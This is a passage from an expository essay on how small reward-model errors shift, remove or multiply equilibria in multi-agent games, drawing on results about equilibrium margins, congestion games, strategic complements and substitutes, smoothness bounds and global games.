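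Lehrer and colleagues proved the same result for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. A mediator who relies on the learned payoffs therefore cannot prevent such jumps. In a variant of the construction, the true game has the equilibrium payoffs of both G and G′, but some learned games arbitrarily close to it have only those of G. All these games are specially built, so the theorem does not imply that every game has a similar game with very different equilibria.

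### When a unique equilibrium stays unique

*Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2008) collects several cases in which a game with only one equilibrium still has only one when the errors in its payoffs are small enough. In two-player games, a unique Nash equilibrium stays unique, as M. J. M. Jansen proved in 1981. With any number of agents, a unique Nash equilibrium stays unique if it is *strict*, meaning that every agent loses by deviating alone. Viossat's main theorem is that a unique correlated equilibrium also stays unique with any number of agents, and that the agents continue to use the same actions.

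With three agents, a small payoff error can turn a unique Nash equilibrium that is not strict into infinitely many equilibria. Viossat gives an example in which three agents sit in a circle and each chooses its first or second action. Each gets 1 if its choice differs from that of the agent before it and 0 otherwise, except that all three get 1 if all choose their first action. That outcome is the only equilibrium, and it is not strict because agent 1 would still get 1 if it alone switched. If an error lowers agent 3's payoff by ε in the outcome where only agent 3 has switched, the first action remains optimal for agent 3 as long as agent 1 chooses its second action with probability at most ε/(1+ε). Each such probability gives an equilibrium in which agents 2 and 3 keep choosing their first action.

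For ε = 0.02, this probability is at most about 2%. Agents 1 and 2 still get 1, and agent 3 gets at least 0.98. The extra equilibria do little harm because the closed-graph property keeps them near the original one.

If a game has several equilibria, small errors can change how many there are. In a game with three actions per agent, Viossat varies the payoff ε that each agent gets when both choose their middle action. At ε = 0 there are three equilibria. If ε is negative, the equilibrium in which both agents choose their middle action vanishes. If ε is positive, that equilibrium remains and a fourth appears, in which each agent chooses its middle action with probability 1/(1+ε) and its last action otherwise. The fourth equilibrium starts close to the middle one and gradually moves away as ε grows. For almost every finite game, however, small enough payoff errors leave the number of equilibria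 unchanged.

### Missing information about one agent

Payoff errors can arise even if the reward models are perfect. Suppose agent 1's payoff depends on agent 2's action, but agent 1 can no longer observe that action. Agent 1 then needs a *proxy payoff* that does not depend on agent 2's action, such as the average, highest or lowest payoff it could get. If agent 2 can change agent 1's payoff by at most ε, any proxy between the lowest and highest possible payoffs is wrong by at most ε.

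In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) studied how much harm this can do in *potential games* with a common objective W between 0 and 1. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its action, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as W does, so an agent that raises its own payoff also raises W. They proved that for every positive ε, there is such a game whose only equilibrium without randomisation has W = 1, but in which any reasonable proxy leads to a single such equilibrium with W at most ε. This holds even if agent 1 chooses its proxy after seeing the whole game.

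Their proof uses a ladder with three agents. Agent 3 chooses a level, and each higher level lowers W by a small step, say 0.01. At each level, agent 1 can hold its position or push on. At the lowest level, its payoffs for agent 2's three possible actions are

- 1, 0.97 and 0.94 if it holds
- 0.98, 1.01 and 0.95 if it pushes on.

Agent 2 takes the action that corresponds to the first number in each list, so agent 1 should hold. But if agent 1 ignores the order of the numbers, pushing on looks better. Sorted from lowest to highest, the numbers for pushing on are 0.95, 0.98 and 1.01, and those for holding are 0.94, 0.97 and 1, so pushing on has the higher average, minimum and maximum.

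When agent 1 pushes on, W falls by 0.02. Agent 3 can then recover 0.01 by moving up a level, where agent 1 faces the same choice again. Each round lowers W by 0.01, and the agents stop only at the top of the ladder, where W is 0.06. Agent 2 never changes agent 1's payoff by more than 0.06. With full information, the agents would move back down the ladder to W = 1.

Such a ladder needs many levels: with steps of 0.01, it has 93 levels and more than 26,000 combinations of actions. Brown and colleagues proved that small potential games are safer if the agents use log-linear learning, a rule under which agents take turns to choose again and strongly favour actions with higher payoffs. If a game has n combinations of actions and the proxy lies between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, W is at least 1 − 8εn in the limit of very little randomness. With four combinations and ε = 0.001, W is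 at least 0.968. For the ladder game, ε would have to be below about 0.000005 for the bound to give any guarantee.

The cooperation game also has only four combinations of actions, but this bound does not apply to it because an agent that switches to cooperation raises its own payoff by 0.01 and welfare by 1. In these potential games, the two gains would be equal.

The results are better if all agents have *identical interests*, so that each agent's payoff is W. If agent 1 uses the highest possible payoff as its proxy, the best outcome remains an equilibrium, and any new equilibria involve randomisation. Agent 1 in effect assumes that agent 2 will do what is best for agent 1, which is justified in equilibrium because the same action is best for agent 2.

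But a game may have several equilibria, and the agents may not reach the best one. Brown and colleagues built another ladder, in which all agents have identical interests, and log-linear learning settles on outcomes with W close to 0 whatever proxy agent 1 uses. Surprisingly, if agent 2's action is also hidden from all the other agents, and they too use the highest possible payoff, log-linear learning leads to a W of at least 1 − ε. The others then all have the same slightly wrong picture of the game, so agent 3 no longer exploits the gap between agent 1's picture and its own.

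### The margin condition

One could object that these examples are rare, because each has an agent that is almost indifferent between two actions. The equilibrium margin, the least that any agent loses by deviating alone, measures how close an equilibrium is to such indifference.

The margin m of an equilibrium without randomisation is the least that any agent would lose by deviating from it in the true game. The reward model may score an agent's equilibrium payoff up to ε too low and its payoff from deviating up to ε too high. Under the reward model, the agent still loses at least m − 2ε by deviating, so the equilibrium survives if 2ε is below m. In the aisle game, the equilibrium where one robot goes and the other waits has a margin of 0.4, so it survives any error below 0.2. The margins in the tidying and cooperation games are 0.03 and 0.01, which are too small to guarantee survival under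 an error of 0.02, since that would require a margin above 0.04.

Lehrer and colleagues used the same condition to build games that resist errors. One of their games has a list of equilibria whose positive payoffs can be chosen freely, but a tiny payoff change can eliminate all but one of these equilibria. When they lowered the payoffs from the tempting deviations by a small amount α, every equilibrium on the list gained a margin of α and survived all errors below α/2.

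An equilibrium in which an agent randomises between two actions has no positive margin, since the agent must be indifferent between them. But it can still be *regular*, which roughly means that the solution to the indifference equations moves smoothly when the payoffs change. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that the equilibria of almost all games are regular, as Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) note in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*.

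In the aisle game's third equilibrium, each robot goes half the time. Compared with waiting, going gains a robot 0.4 if the other waits and loses it 0.4 if the other goes. If errors of 0.02 in the individual rewards change this gain and loss to 0.44 and 0.36, the equilibrium shifts slightly, and each robot goes 55% of the time. But if the gain and loss were both 0.02, the same errors could raise the gain to 0.06 and turn the loss into a gain of 0.02. Going would then be better whatever the other robot did, and the mixed equilibrium would vanish. So even a regular equilibrium moves smoothly only while the errors are small compared with the incentives.

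A large margin also doesn't prevent new equilibria from appearing elsewhere. If defecting on a cooperator pays 0.5 instead of 0.99 in the true cooperation game, mutual cooperation is still the only equilibrium, and its margin is now 0.5. If the reward models then score cooperating with a defector at −0.01 instead of 0.01, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium with the same margin, but mutual defection becomes one too, because cooperating alone now seems to lose 0.01. A third equilibrium also appears, in which each agent cooperates about 2% of the time. This fits a theorem in Dán's slides that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria.

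But the agents are unlikely to end up at this new equilibrium. Each prefers to defect only if it expects the other to cooperate less than 2% of the time, so agents that start with almost any other expectations will learn to cooperate. In the original cooperation game, by contrast, defection was dominant under the learned payoffs, so agents that learn from them end up defecting wherever they start. No new equilibria can appear if each agent's equilibrium action beats every alternative by more than 2ε whatever the others do.

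### How rare fragile games are

Some evidence that the worst cases are rare comes from *congestion games*, in which agents choose resources such as roads, and each resource costs more when more agents use it. Researchers measure the harm from selfish choices by the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that in the games with the highest price of anarchy, every agent is exactly indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome. The paper concludes that such equilibria are likely to be rare.

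They also computed how the upper bound on the price of anarchy depends on what they call the stability margin. This margin is the extra cost each agent would bear by switching alone from the equilibrium to its action in the best outcome, summed over all agents and divided by the equilibrium's total cost. In their examples, the bound fell steadily as the margin grew, with or without road tolls. So in this class of games, an equilibrium that agents strongly prefer to keep cannot be very bad for the group.

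Piliouras and colleagues found that standard learning processes move away from the worst-case equilibria in several textbook congestion games. They add that if a slight change in payoffs makes such an equilibrium strict, learning reaches it from only a negligible share of starting points. A jump can also improve the outcome. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) shows that when some agents are compromised, arbitrarily small changes to the worst-case games can make their equilibria optimal.

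Congestion games also limit how far any jump can go. In many of them, if s is any combination of actions and s* is the best one, the costs to the agents when each switches alone from s to its action in s* sum to at most λC(s*) + μC(s), where C is the total cost, and λ and μ are constants with μ below 1. In an equilibrium of the learned game, no agent can save more than 2ε by switching, so with n agents

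C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s) + 2nε, and therefore C(s) ≤ (λC(s*) + 2nε)/(1−μ).

For straight-line costs ax + b, where x is the number of users and neither a nor b is negative, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. The total cost in a learned equilibrium is at most 3nε more than 2.5 times the minimum. Without reward errors, it could already be 2.5 times the minimum, so the errors add little to the worst case. Traffic with very many drivers is even less sensitive. *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (2016) shows that when all drivers start at the same point, a small relative error ε in the travel times can raise the total cost by at most a fraction proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality grows with the size of the network.

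These guarantees depend on the form of the true costs. Piliouras and colleagues consider a machine that needs one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it has to cool down in between. Its cost for x users is 2x − 1, which is positive and increasing for every possible number of users, but the constant term b is negative. If the model allows such costs, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even in games with two agents and two strategies each. Curves fitted to real data often have negative coefficients, so a developer cannot assume that the guarantees apply.

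Theorems about almost all games also do not settle whether a particular reward model is accurate enough. They guarantee that some positive error is harmless in almost every game. But the developer's data and training determine ε, and the task determines the margin, so ε may be too large for a particular game. In the cooperation game, if t is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 0 is zero, but the probability that it is within 0.04 of 0 is 4%.

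This probability rises with the number of agents and actions, because the margin is the smallest loss over all possible deviations. In a crude model, each deviation from an equilibrium reduces the deviating agent's reward by an independent random amount between 0 and 1. With two agents and two actions each, there are two deviations, and the chance that both losses exceed 0.04 is 92%. With five agents and ten actions each, there are 45 deviations, and the chance that all the losses exceed 0.04 is only 16%. In games with several moves, exact ties can arise even from typical rewards, because different strategies may lead to the same outcome.

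A small margin is often harmless, though. A language model can phrase the same offer in many ways that earn almost the same reward, and it hardly matters if an error makes it switch from one to another. The dangerous deviations are those that barely change the agent's own reward but greatly affect others, such as not warning another agent of a fault.

People may also create small margins on purpose. An operator that wants to pay agents as little as possible to cooperate will choose an amount that barely makes cooperation worthwhile. With an ε of 0.02, paying more would be safer. In the cooperation game, adding a known bonus of 0.04 to the reward model's score for cooperating would raise the true margin from 0.01 to 0.05. Cooperation would then remain dominant under every error of up to 0.02, and the bonus would protect each agent from losing 0.99 when the other defects.

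## How agents' responses to one another magnify errors

Outcomes in the cooperation game jumped because each agent had only two actions, so an error either switched an agent's choice or had no effect. Many choices are matters of degree, such as how much to spend or what price to ask. A small error then moves one agent's choice slightly, the other agents adjust, and the first agent adjusts to them. These adjustments don't cause a jump, but they can add up to more than the original error.

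### A model with gradual choices

Suppose that several agents each write one chapter of a joint report and choose how much effort x to put into it. An agent's payoff is

a·x − x²/2 + b·x·x̄,

where x̄ is the average effort of the other agents. The number a is what a unit of effort is worth by itself, x²/2 is the cost of the effort, and b measures how the others' effort changes the value of the agent's own. If b is positive, the agents' efforts are *strategic complements*, meaning that each agent does more when the others do more. A carefully checked chapter may be worth more in a carefully checked report, for example. If b is negative, they are *strategic substitutes*, and each agent does less when the others do more. Sales agents that decide how much to offer in the same market are in this position, because each unit lowers the price for everyone. We assume that b lies between −1 and 1,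 so an agent's response is always smaller than the change that caused it.

An agent's best effort is a + b·x̄. If every agent chooses its best effort, they all choose the equilibrium effort a/(1−b). When a = 1 and b = 0.4, each agent's effort is 1.667 and its payoff is 1.389.

Suppose a reward model overrates a by ε. Here ε is the error in the reward per unit of effort, so the reward itself is off by εx. With ε = 0.01 and efforts between 0 and 2, this error is at most 0.02, as in the earlier examples. If the other agents' efforts stay fixed, the agent with this reward model puts in ε too much effort and loses ε²/2, or 0.00005. The general bound for a single agent, twice the largest reward error, allows a loss of 0.04.

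If all the reward models overrate a by ε, every agent first raises its effort by ε. The others' extra effort then makes a further increase of bε worthwhile, which makes another b²ε worthwhile, and so on. In total, each agent's effort rises by

ε + bε + b²ε + … = ε/(1−b).

For b = 0.4, the rise is 0.0167. For b = 0.9, it is 0.1, ten times the error.

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the extra effort raises each agent's true payoff by about 0.011. If the reward models underrate a by 0.01 instead, each payoff falls by about 0.011. Payoffs move in the same direction as the error because each agent ignores how much its effort helps the others, and so puts in too little effort in the true equilibrium. An error that makes them all work harder brings them closer to the best outcome. When b is negative, effort harms the others, so overrating a lowers payoffs. For a small error ε, each agent's payoff changes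 by about abε/(1−b)².

Regardless of the effect on welfare, each agent's private loss is still only 0.00005, because its effort is 0.01 away from the best response to what the others actually do. Each agent's payoff changes by more than 200 times that amount.

### Shared and separate errors

So far, all the reward models had the same error, as they would if the agents shared one model. Now suppose two agents have separate models, and one model overrates a by ε while the other underrates it by ε. If b is positive, the first agent's extra effort encourages the second to do more, which partly offsets the second agent's error, and each effort shifts by only ε/(1+b). If b is negative, the first agent's extra effort makes the second do even less, and the same formula gives a shift larger than ε. The table shows the shifts for ε = 0.01.

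| | Both agents overrate a | One overrates a, the other underrates it |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.4 | both efforts rise by 0.017 | one rises and one falls by 0.007 |
| b = −0.4 | both efforts rise by 0.007 | one rises and one falls by 0.017 |

Complements therefore magnify shared errors, and substitutes magnify opposite ones. With substitutes (a = 1 and b = −0.4), opposite errors raise the payoff of the agent that overrates a by 0.0047 and lower the other's by 0.0048, so welfare hardly changes. A shared error of the same size lowers both payoffs by 0.002. Separate reward models thus mainly move payoffs from one agent to another when actions are substitutes. A shared reward model can make every agent worse off, and by more when actions are complements.

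Independent errors matter less in larger groups. The agents' average error shifts the average effort by 1/(1−b) times its size. The difference between an agent's error and the average shifts that agent's effort by only 1/(1 + b/(n−1)) times its size, where n is the number of agents. This factor is close to 1 for large n. If 100 agents with b = 0.9 have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average error is typically about 0.001, and the average effort shifts by about 0.01. If they all share an error of 0.01, it shifts by 0.1. Separate reward models are therefore much safer for large groups with complementary actions, but only if their errors are independent.

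The effect of an error also depends on how agents with accurate reward models respond to the others. *Irrationality-proofness* (Mandler, 2013) mentions work from the 1980s by Haltiwanger and Waldman, who found that the effect of irrational agents on an equilibrium depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. In the effort model, suppose that half of a very large population overrates a by 0.01. If b = 0.4, the accurate agents raise their own effort by 0.0033, which adds to the error's effect. If b = −0.4, they lower it by 0.0014, which offsets part of the effect.

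### Why private losses are so small

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described the general principle in 1985. An agent's payoff is nearly flat around its best action, so a small mistake of size d reduces that payoff by an amount proportional to d², a *second-order* loss. But the agent's action is usually not the one that would be best for the other agents, so the mistake changes their payoffs by an amount proportional to d, a *first-order* effect. Akerlof and Yellen used this to explain recessions. A firm that fails to adjust its prices after a fall in the money supply loses very little, but if many firms do the same, output and employment can fall noticeably.

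As reward models improve, the welfare change shrinks more slowly than the private loss. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001 in the effort model, the private loss shrinks by a factor of 100 but the welfare change by only a factor of 10, leaving the welfare change about 2,200 times the private loss.

This makes it hard to check a group of agents by testing each one's choices. If a developer finds that no agent could gain more than α by changing its effort, the errors in a can still be as large as √(2α). For α = 0.00005, the errors can reach 0.01, enough to change each agent's payoff by 0.011. To rule out a payoff change one-tenth as large, the developer would need to measure each agent's possible gain 100 times more precisely.

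The first-order effect disappears if every agent's reward includes its effect on the others. If the agents in the example maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, each chooses an effort of 5 and gets a payoff of 2.5. When they all overrate a by 0.01, their efforts rise by 0.05, three times as much as before. But each agent loses only 0.00025, because small changes in effort barely affect the total payoff near its maximum. An operator that owns all the agents can train them this way, but competing firms have little reason to.

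### Strongly monotone games

The effort model is simple enough to solve, but the same reasoning works for a broad class of games with gradual choices. Let x be the list of all agents' actions, and let F(x) list how much each agent would lose per unit by slightly increasing its own action. In the effort model, agent i's entry is xᵢ − a − b·x̄. A game is *strongly monotone* if there is a constant κ > 0 such that, for any two lists of actions x and y,

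(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ κ‖x − y‖²,

where the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between them. Roughly, if the actions move away from an equilibrium, the agents' incentives push them back with a strength of at least κ times the distance. Wood, Zamzam and Dall'Anese (2023), in *Solving Decision-Dependent Games by Learning from Feedback*, recall that such a game has exactly one equilibrium if the sets of possible actions are bounded, closed and convex.

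This condition also limits how far reward errors can move the equilibrium. Let x* be the true equilibrium, x̂ the learned one and F̂ the learned version of F. Since no agent can gain by moving its action in either game,

F(x*) · (x̂ − x*) ≥ 0 and F̂(x̂) · (x* − x̂) ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities and using strong monotonicity gives

κ‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ (F(x̂) − F(x*)) · (x̂ − x*) ≤ (F(x̂) − F̂(x̂)) · (x̂ − x*) ≤ e‖x̂ − x*‖,

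where e is the length of the list of errors in F at x̂. The equilibrium therefore moves by at most e/κ. With two agents in the effort model, κ is 1 − |b|, and the bound is exact for the worst combination of errors. If n agents share the error ε, e is ε√n. In the cooperation game, by contrast, an agent's incentive to cooperate does not depend on how often anyone cooperates, so κ is 0 and there is no bound.

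The bound requires accurate marginal rewards, which accurate rewards don't guarantee. A reward model can be within 0.02 of the true reward everywhere and still have small ripples whose steep slopes make its marginal rewards inaccurate. Suppose a developer has two agents with b = 0.4 and knows only that the reward model's error is at most 0.02. By the 2ε theorem, each agent could gain up to 0.04 by deviating, so its effort can be up to √0.08 ≈ 0.28 from its best response. The agents' responses to each other can magnify this to a shift of up to 0.47, compared with 0.017 when the error was a constant 0.01 per unit of effort. The 0.47 bound shrinks only with the square root of the reward error, so a model that is 100 times more accurate reduces it by a factor of 10.

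In the charging game studied by Wood and colleagues, κ depends on how strongly demand reacts to prices. Operators of electric car charging stations set prices, and demand at each station depends on all the operators' prices. The operators first estimate this dependence from data and then compute equilibrium prices. In the paper's example, κ is 1 − 2‖B‖, where ‖B‖ measures the strength of demand's reaction. If ‖B‖ is 0.4, κ is 0.2, and errors in marginal profit can move the prices by up to five times the size of the errors.

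Wood and colleagues prove that each operator's estimated cost function approaches the true one as observations increase, apart from an error that remains if the demand model has the wrong form. Their bound on how much an operator's true costs differ between the learned and true equilibria is weaker, because it includes a term that is proportional to the range of possible prices and does not shrink with more data. The bound does not use strong monotonicity. In a strongly monotone game, the learned equilibrium prices must converge to the true ones if the errors in marginal profit go to zero.

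Agents can also correct their rewards while they learn to play. Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn (2013), in *Distributed computation of equilibria in misspecified convex stochastic Nash games*, point out that agents that stop estimating an unknown payoff parameter too early compute the wrong equilibrium. In their method, every agent repeatedly takes a small step towards a higher payoff and another towards a better estimate of the parameter. In strongly monotone games, the actions then converge to the true equilibrium. After K steps, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/K, the same rate as when the agents know the parameter from the start, but with a larger constant. For reward models, this would mean collecting new comparisons throughout training. The result assumes that the payoff formula is right except for the unknown parameter, and that the agents' play doesn't affect the data on the parameter.

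### When a wrong reward pays

An agent's errors can also benefit it by changing how other agents behave. Take two agents with a = 1 and b = 0.5. With accurate reward models, each chooses an effort of 2 and receives a payoff of 2. If agent 1's model overestimates a by 0.03 and agent 2 adapts, their efforts rise to 2.04 and 2.02, and agent 1's true payoff rises to about 2.02. If agent 2 had kept its effort at 2, the error would have reduced agent 1's true payoff by 0.00045.

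Much larger biases can help agent 1 even more. Its best bias against an accurate opponent is 0.75, which raises its payoff to 2.25, and any bias between 0 and 1.5 is better than none. Agent 2 also gains in this case, because the agents' efforts help each other. With b = −0.5, agent 2 responds to agent 1's extra effort by reducing its own. A bias of 0.25 then raises agent 1's payoff from 0.222 to 0.25 and lowers agent 2's from 0.222 to 0.125.

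Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed that a firm's owners can gain by paying a manager partly for sales instead of only for profit. The manager then produces more than would maximise profit at the rivals' current output, and the rivals cut back. But when all owners do this, total output rises and all the firms can earn less.

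Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, studied what happens when biases spread according to how well they pay. Their example is equivalent to the two-agent effort model with b between −½ and ½. Pairs of agents from a large population play the game according to their biased rewards, and types with higher true payoffs become more common. Whatever the starting mix, as long as it includes every possible bias, the whole population ends up overrating a by

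ab²/(1 − b − b²).

This is positive whether b is positive or negative, so accurate agents die out unless b is 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the final bias is 0.36, and each agent's payoff rises from 1.39 to 1.76. With b = −0.4, the final bias is 0.13, and each agent's payoff falls from 0.255 to 0.221. With substitutes, each agent gains from its own bias but loses more from the other's.

Their companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), shows that in almost every game and for almost every family of biases, some amount of bias benefits the agent that has it. The reason is again that a small bias directly lowers the agent's payoff by only a second-order amount, while the other agents' responses change that payoff in proportion to the bias. Which direction of bias helps depends on the game.

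A firm could end up with a biased reward model without planning to. If it tries several reward models and keeps the one whose agent earns the most in deployment, it selects for biases that influence other firms' agents. More accurate preference data could then lower its profits.

These gains depend on the other agents' responses. Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, note that a misperception can help an agent when others recognise it and what it implies for the agent's behaviour. They add that this argument assumes agents maximise their perceived payoffs, and that agents that don't may do better. However, *What to maximize if you must* shows that accurate agents need not win out even when agents observe one another's preferences imperfectly. In the example above, agent 2 only has to adjust to agent 1's effort and doesn't need to know anything about agent 1's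 reward model.

### Welfare bounds that survive reward errors

In some games, welfare cannot fall very far even though errors affect everyone. The method that we used for congestion costs also works for payoffs. Let W(s) be welfare when the agents play s, and let s* be the outcome with the highest welfare. A game is *smooth* if there are constants λ > 0 and μ ≥ 0 such that, for every s,

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s).

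The left side adds up what each agent would get if it alone switched to its part of the best outcome. If s is an approximate equilibrium with slack α, the agents' current payoffs add up to at least the left side minus nα, where n is the number of agents. This gives

W(s) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s) − nα, and therefore W(s) ≥ (λW(s*) − nα)/(1 + μ).

For an equilibrium of the learned game, α is at most 2ε, where ε is again the largest reward error. Reward errors therefore lower the guaranteed welfare by at most 2nε/(1 + μ).

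For example, suppose ten agents each choose a site to search, and agents at the same site split its value equally. Welfare is the total value of the sites searched. Suppose also that there are enough valuable sites that the best outcome sends every agent to a different one. An agent that switches alone to its site in that outcome gets the site's full value if nobody else is searching there. The payoffs from these individual switches therefore add up to at least the value of the best-outcome sites that nobody currently searches, which is at least W(s*) − W(s). This makes the game smooth with λ = μ = 1. If the best possible welfare is 10, every exact equilibrium has a welfare of at least 5. A reward error of 0.02 lowers this guarantee only to 4.8.

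Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, developed this kind of argument into a general theory. The bounds also hold for randomised and correlated equilibria, and for the average outcome of agents that keep learning, even if their behaviour never settles. These learning agents only need low *regret*, meaning that each does nearly as well on average as it would have done by always taking any one action. If an agent's average regret is r under its reward model, it is at most r + 2ε under the true rewards, so r + 2ε can replace α in the bound.

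The bound isn't useful in the cooperation game because an agent that cooperates with a defector receives only 0.01. If both agents defect, the left side of the smoothness condition is 0.02, while the best possible welfare is 2. So λ can be at most 0.01, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful even without reward errors. For λ to be large enough, agents that do their part in the best outcome must keep a fair share of its value even when the others don't do theirs, but in the cooperation game nearly all of that value goes to the other agent.

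Shared errors can also cause problems when agents do not know one another's preferences. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows that, for a suitable class of smooth games, price-of-anarchy bounds proved for agents who know one another's preferences carry over in full to agents who do not, provided the preferences are statistically independent. No such general result holds for correlated preferences, which agents would have if their reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

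Mandler proved that in a competitive market, no matter how many traders choose irrationally, the rational ones could not do better by withdrawing and trading only among themselves. But a single irrational trader can be enough to make the whole market inefficient. Mandler also assumed that all traders take prices as given, which large AI purchasing agents might not do.

### Misjudged costs in traffic

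Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, analysed drivers who misjudge travel costs in a network with so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. They compare the true total cost of the equilibrium that these drivers reach with the lowest possible total cost. To bound this ratio, they use a version of smoothness that includes both the true cost c and the perceived cost ĉ of a road. For any amounts of traffic x and x′, it requires

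c(x)x + ĉ(x)(x′ − x) ≤ λc(x′)x′ + μc(x)x,

with μ below 1. Let x be the traffic on each road in the drivers' equilibrium and x′ the traffic in the best outcome. When we add up this inequality over all roads, the terms ĉ(x)(x′ − x) sum to at least 0, because drivers use only routes that seem cheapest to them. The true total cost is therefore at most λ/(1−μ) times the minimum. This proof, which Meir and Parkes credit to Bonifaci and colleagues, applies when all drivers misjudge costs in the same way.

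If costs rise linearly with traffic, drivers who perceive costs accurately can produce a total cost up to 4/3 of the lowest possible. Meir and Parkes' results imply that if all drivers misjudge costs in the same way, by at most 2%, this limit rises by only about 4%, to 4/3 × 1.02² ≈ 1.39.

Large errors can multiply the average cost by an arbitrarily large factor. In one example, drivers choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road whose cost is proportional to its traffic. Suppose the second road costs 0.1 when everyone uses it, but the drivers plan as if it carried 20 times its actual traffic. Half of them then take the first road, and the average cost is 0.525 instead of 0.1. Raising the factor of 20 and lowering the second road's cost to match can make the ratio between these two averages arbitrarily large.

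But a moderate amount of the same pessimism helps. If travel time on each road is a linear function of traffic and every driver plans for exactly twice the actual traffic, the equilibrium has the lowest possible total travel time. Each driver's overestimate then equals the delay they cause to others, so it has the same effect as an optimal toll. In another example, drivers who estimate traffic accurately take a shortcut, and total travel time is 63% above the minimum. Drivers who plan for three times the actual traffic avoid the shortcut, and the total is less than 2% above the minimum.

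When drivers misjudge costs in different ways, the known guarantees are weaker. If costs rise in a straight line with traffic and errors are at most 2% in either direction, a theorem by Meir and Parkes limits the total cost to about 2.17 times the minimum in any network. Most of the increase from 1.39 comes from the proof method, which gives a factor of 2 even without errors.

Their most reassuring result is that other drivers' errors can do only limited harm to a driver who judges travel times accurately. If all drivers have the same start and destination, and the network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, an accurate driver's trip never takes longer than it would if all drivers were accurate. This holds however wrong the others are, and even if they are trying to cause delays. In networks with routes that cut across several others, the trip may take longer, but never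 longer than if all drivers were accurate and there were k times as many of them, where k depends on the layout and is 2 for the simplest such network. The accurate agent in the cooperation game lacked this kind of protection. Drivers have it because crowded roads put others off, and because accurate drivers can switch to the roads that the others leave free.

### Whether learning still settles

All these bounds except the one for low regret assume that the agents reach or come close to an equilibrium, but small reward errors can prevent that. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives the following example, in which agents take turns switching to a better action.

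| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 0 | 0.01, 2 |

From any starting point, both agents end up playing B. But if agent 1's reward model scores the 0.01 as −0.01, agent 1 switches to A when both play B. Agent 2 then also switches to A, agent 1 goes back to B, agent 2 follows, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle includes an outcome in which agent 2 could gain 2 by switching, so the agents do not stay close to an equilibrium.

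This cannot happen in a potential game, because any change that improves an agent's own reward raises the common objective W by the same amount, so the agents can't return to an earlier outcome. Candogan and colleagues asked whether games close to potential games also avoid this problem. They measure the distance δ between two games as the largest difference between them in what an agent gains by changing its own action. If the true game is a potential game and the reward error is at most ε, the distance δ between the true game and the learned game is at most 2ε.

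Suppose the agents go around a cycle in the learned game. In the potential game, the gains and losses around the same cycle add up to 0, because W returns to its starting value. In the learned game, they can add up to at most δ times the number of steps. Since every step is an improvement in the learned game, no single step can gain more than this total. A cycle that visits each outcome at most once has at most h steps, where h is the number of outcomes in the game. The agents therefore eventually stay within the approximate equilibria of the learned game with slack δh. In the true game, the slack is at most 2ε(h + 1).

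For the two warehouse robots, which play a potential game with four outcomes, a reward error of 0.02 gives a slack of at most 0.2. But five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 outcomes, and the bound is then about 4,000, far more than any payoff. The theorem is therefore informative only for small games or extremely accurate reward models. Candogan and colleagues also show how to find the potential game closest to a given game using convex optimisation, which computers can do reliably. A developer could use this to measure δ directly from the learned payoffs, and δ may be much smaller than 2ε. In the example with A and B, δ would be about 1, a sign that learning may never settle.

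## Doubt about what other agents' reward models say

An agent that a firm prepares in private has to guess what rewards other firms' reward models assign, and its best evidence is its own reward model. This uncertainty can remove an equilibrium even when the equilibrium margin is many times the reward error.

### A joint investment with private reward models

Suppose two agents from different firms each decide whether to invest in a joint project.

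| | Agent 2 invests | Agent 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Agent 1 does not invest | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents know θ, investing is dominant when θ is above 1, and not investing is dominant when θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both agents invest and one where neither does. At θ = 0.4, their margins are 0.4 and 0.6, so by the margin condition a reward error of 0.02 is far too small to eliminate either one.

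The outcome changes if each agent sees only its own estimate of θ. Economists call this a *global game*, after *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993). Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything in a wide range, and each agent's reward model gives an estimate x, equal to θ plus an independent error that is equally likely to be anything between −0.02 and 0.02. The following argument is the one *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives for normally distributed errors.

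An agent with an estimate below 0 doesn't invest, because it expects to lose even if the other agent invests. If an agent's estimate is 0.01, there is a 28% chance that the other agent's estimate is below 0 and that it therefore won't invest. Even if the other agent invests in all other cases, investing earns only 0.01 − 0.28 = −0.27 on average. The same calculation rules out investing at every estimate below 0.030.

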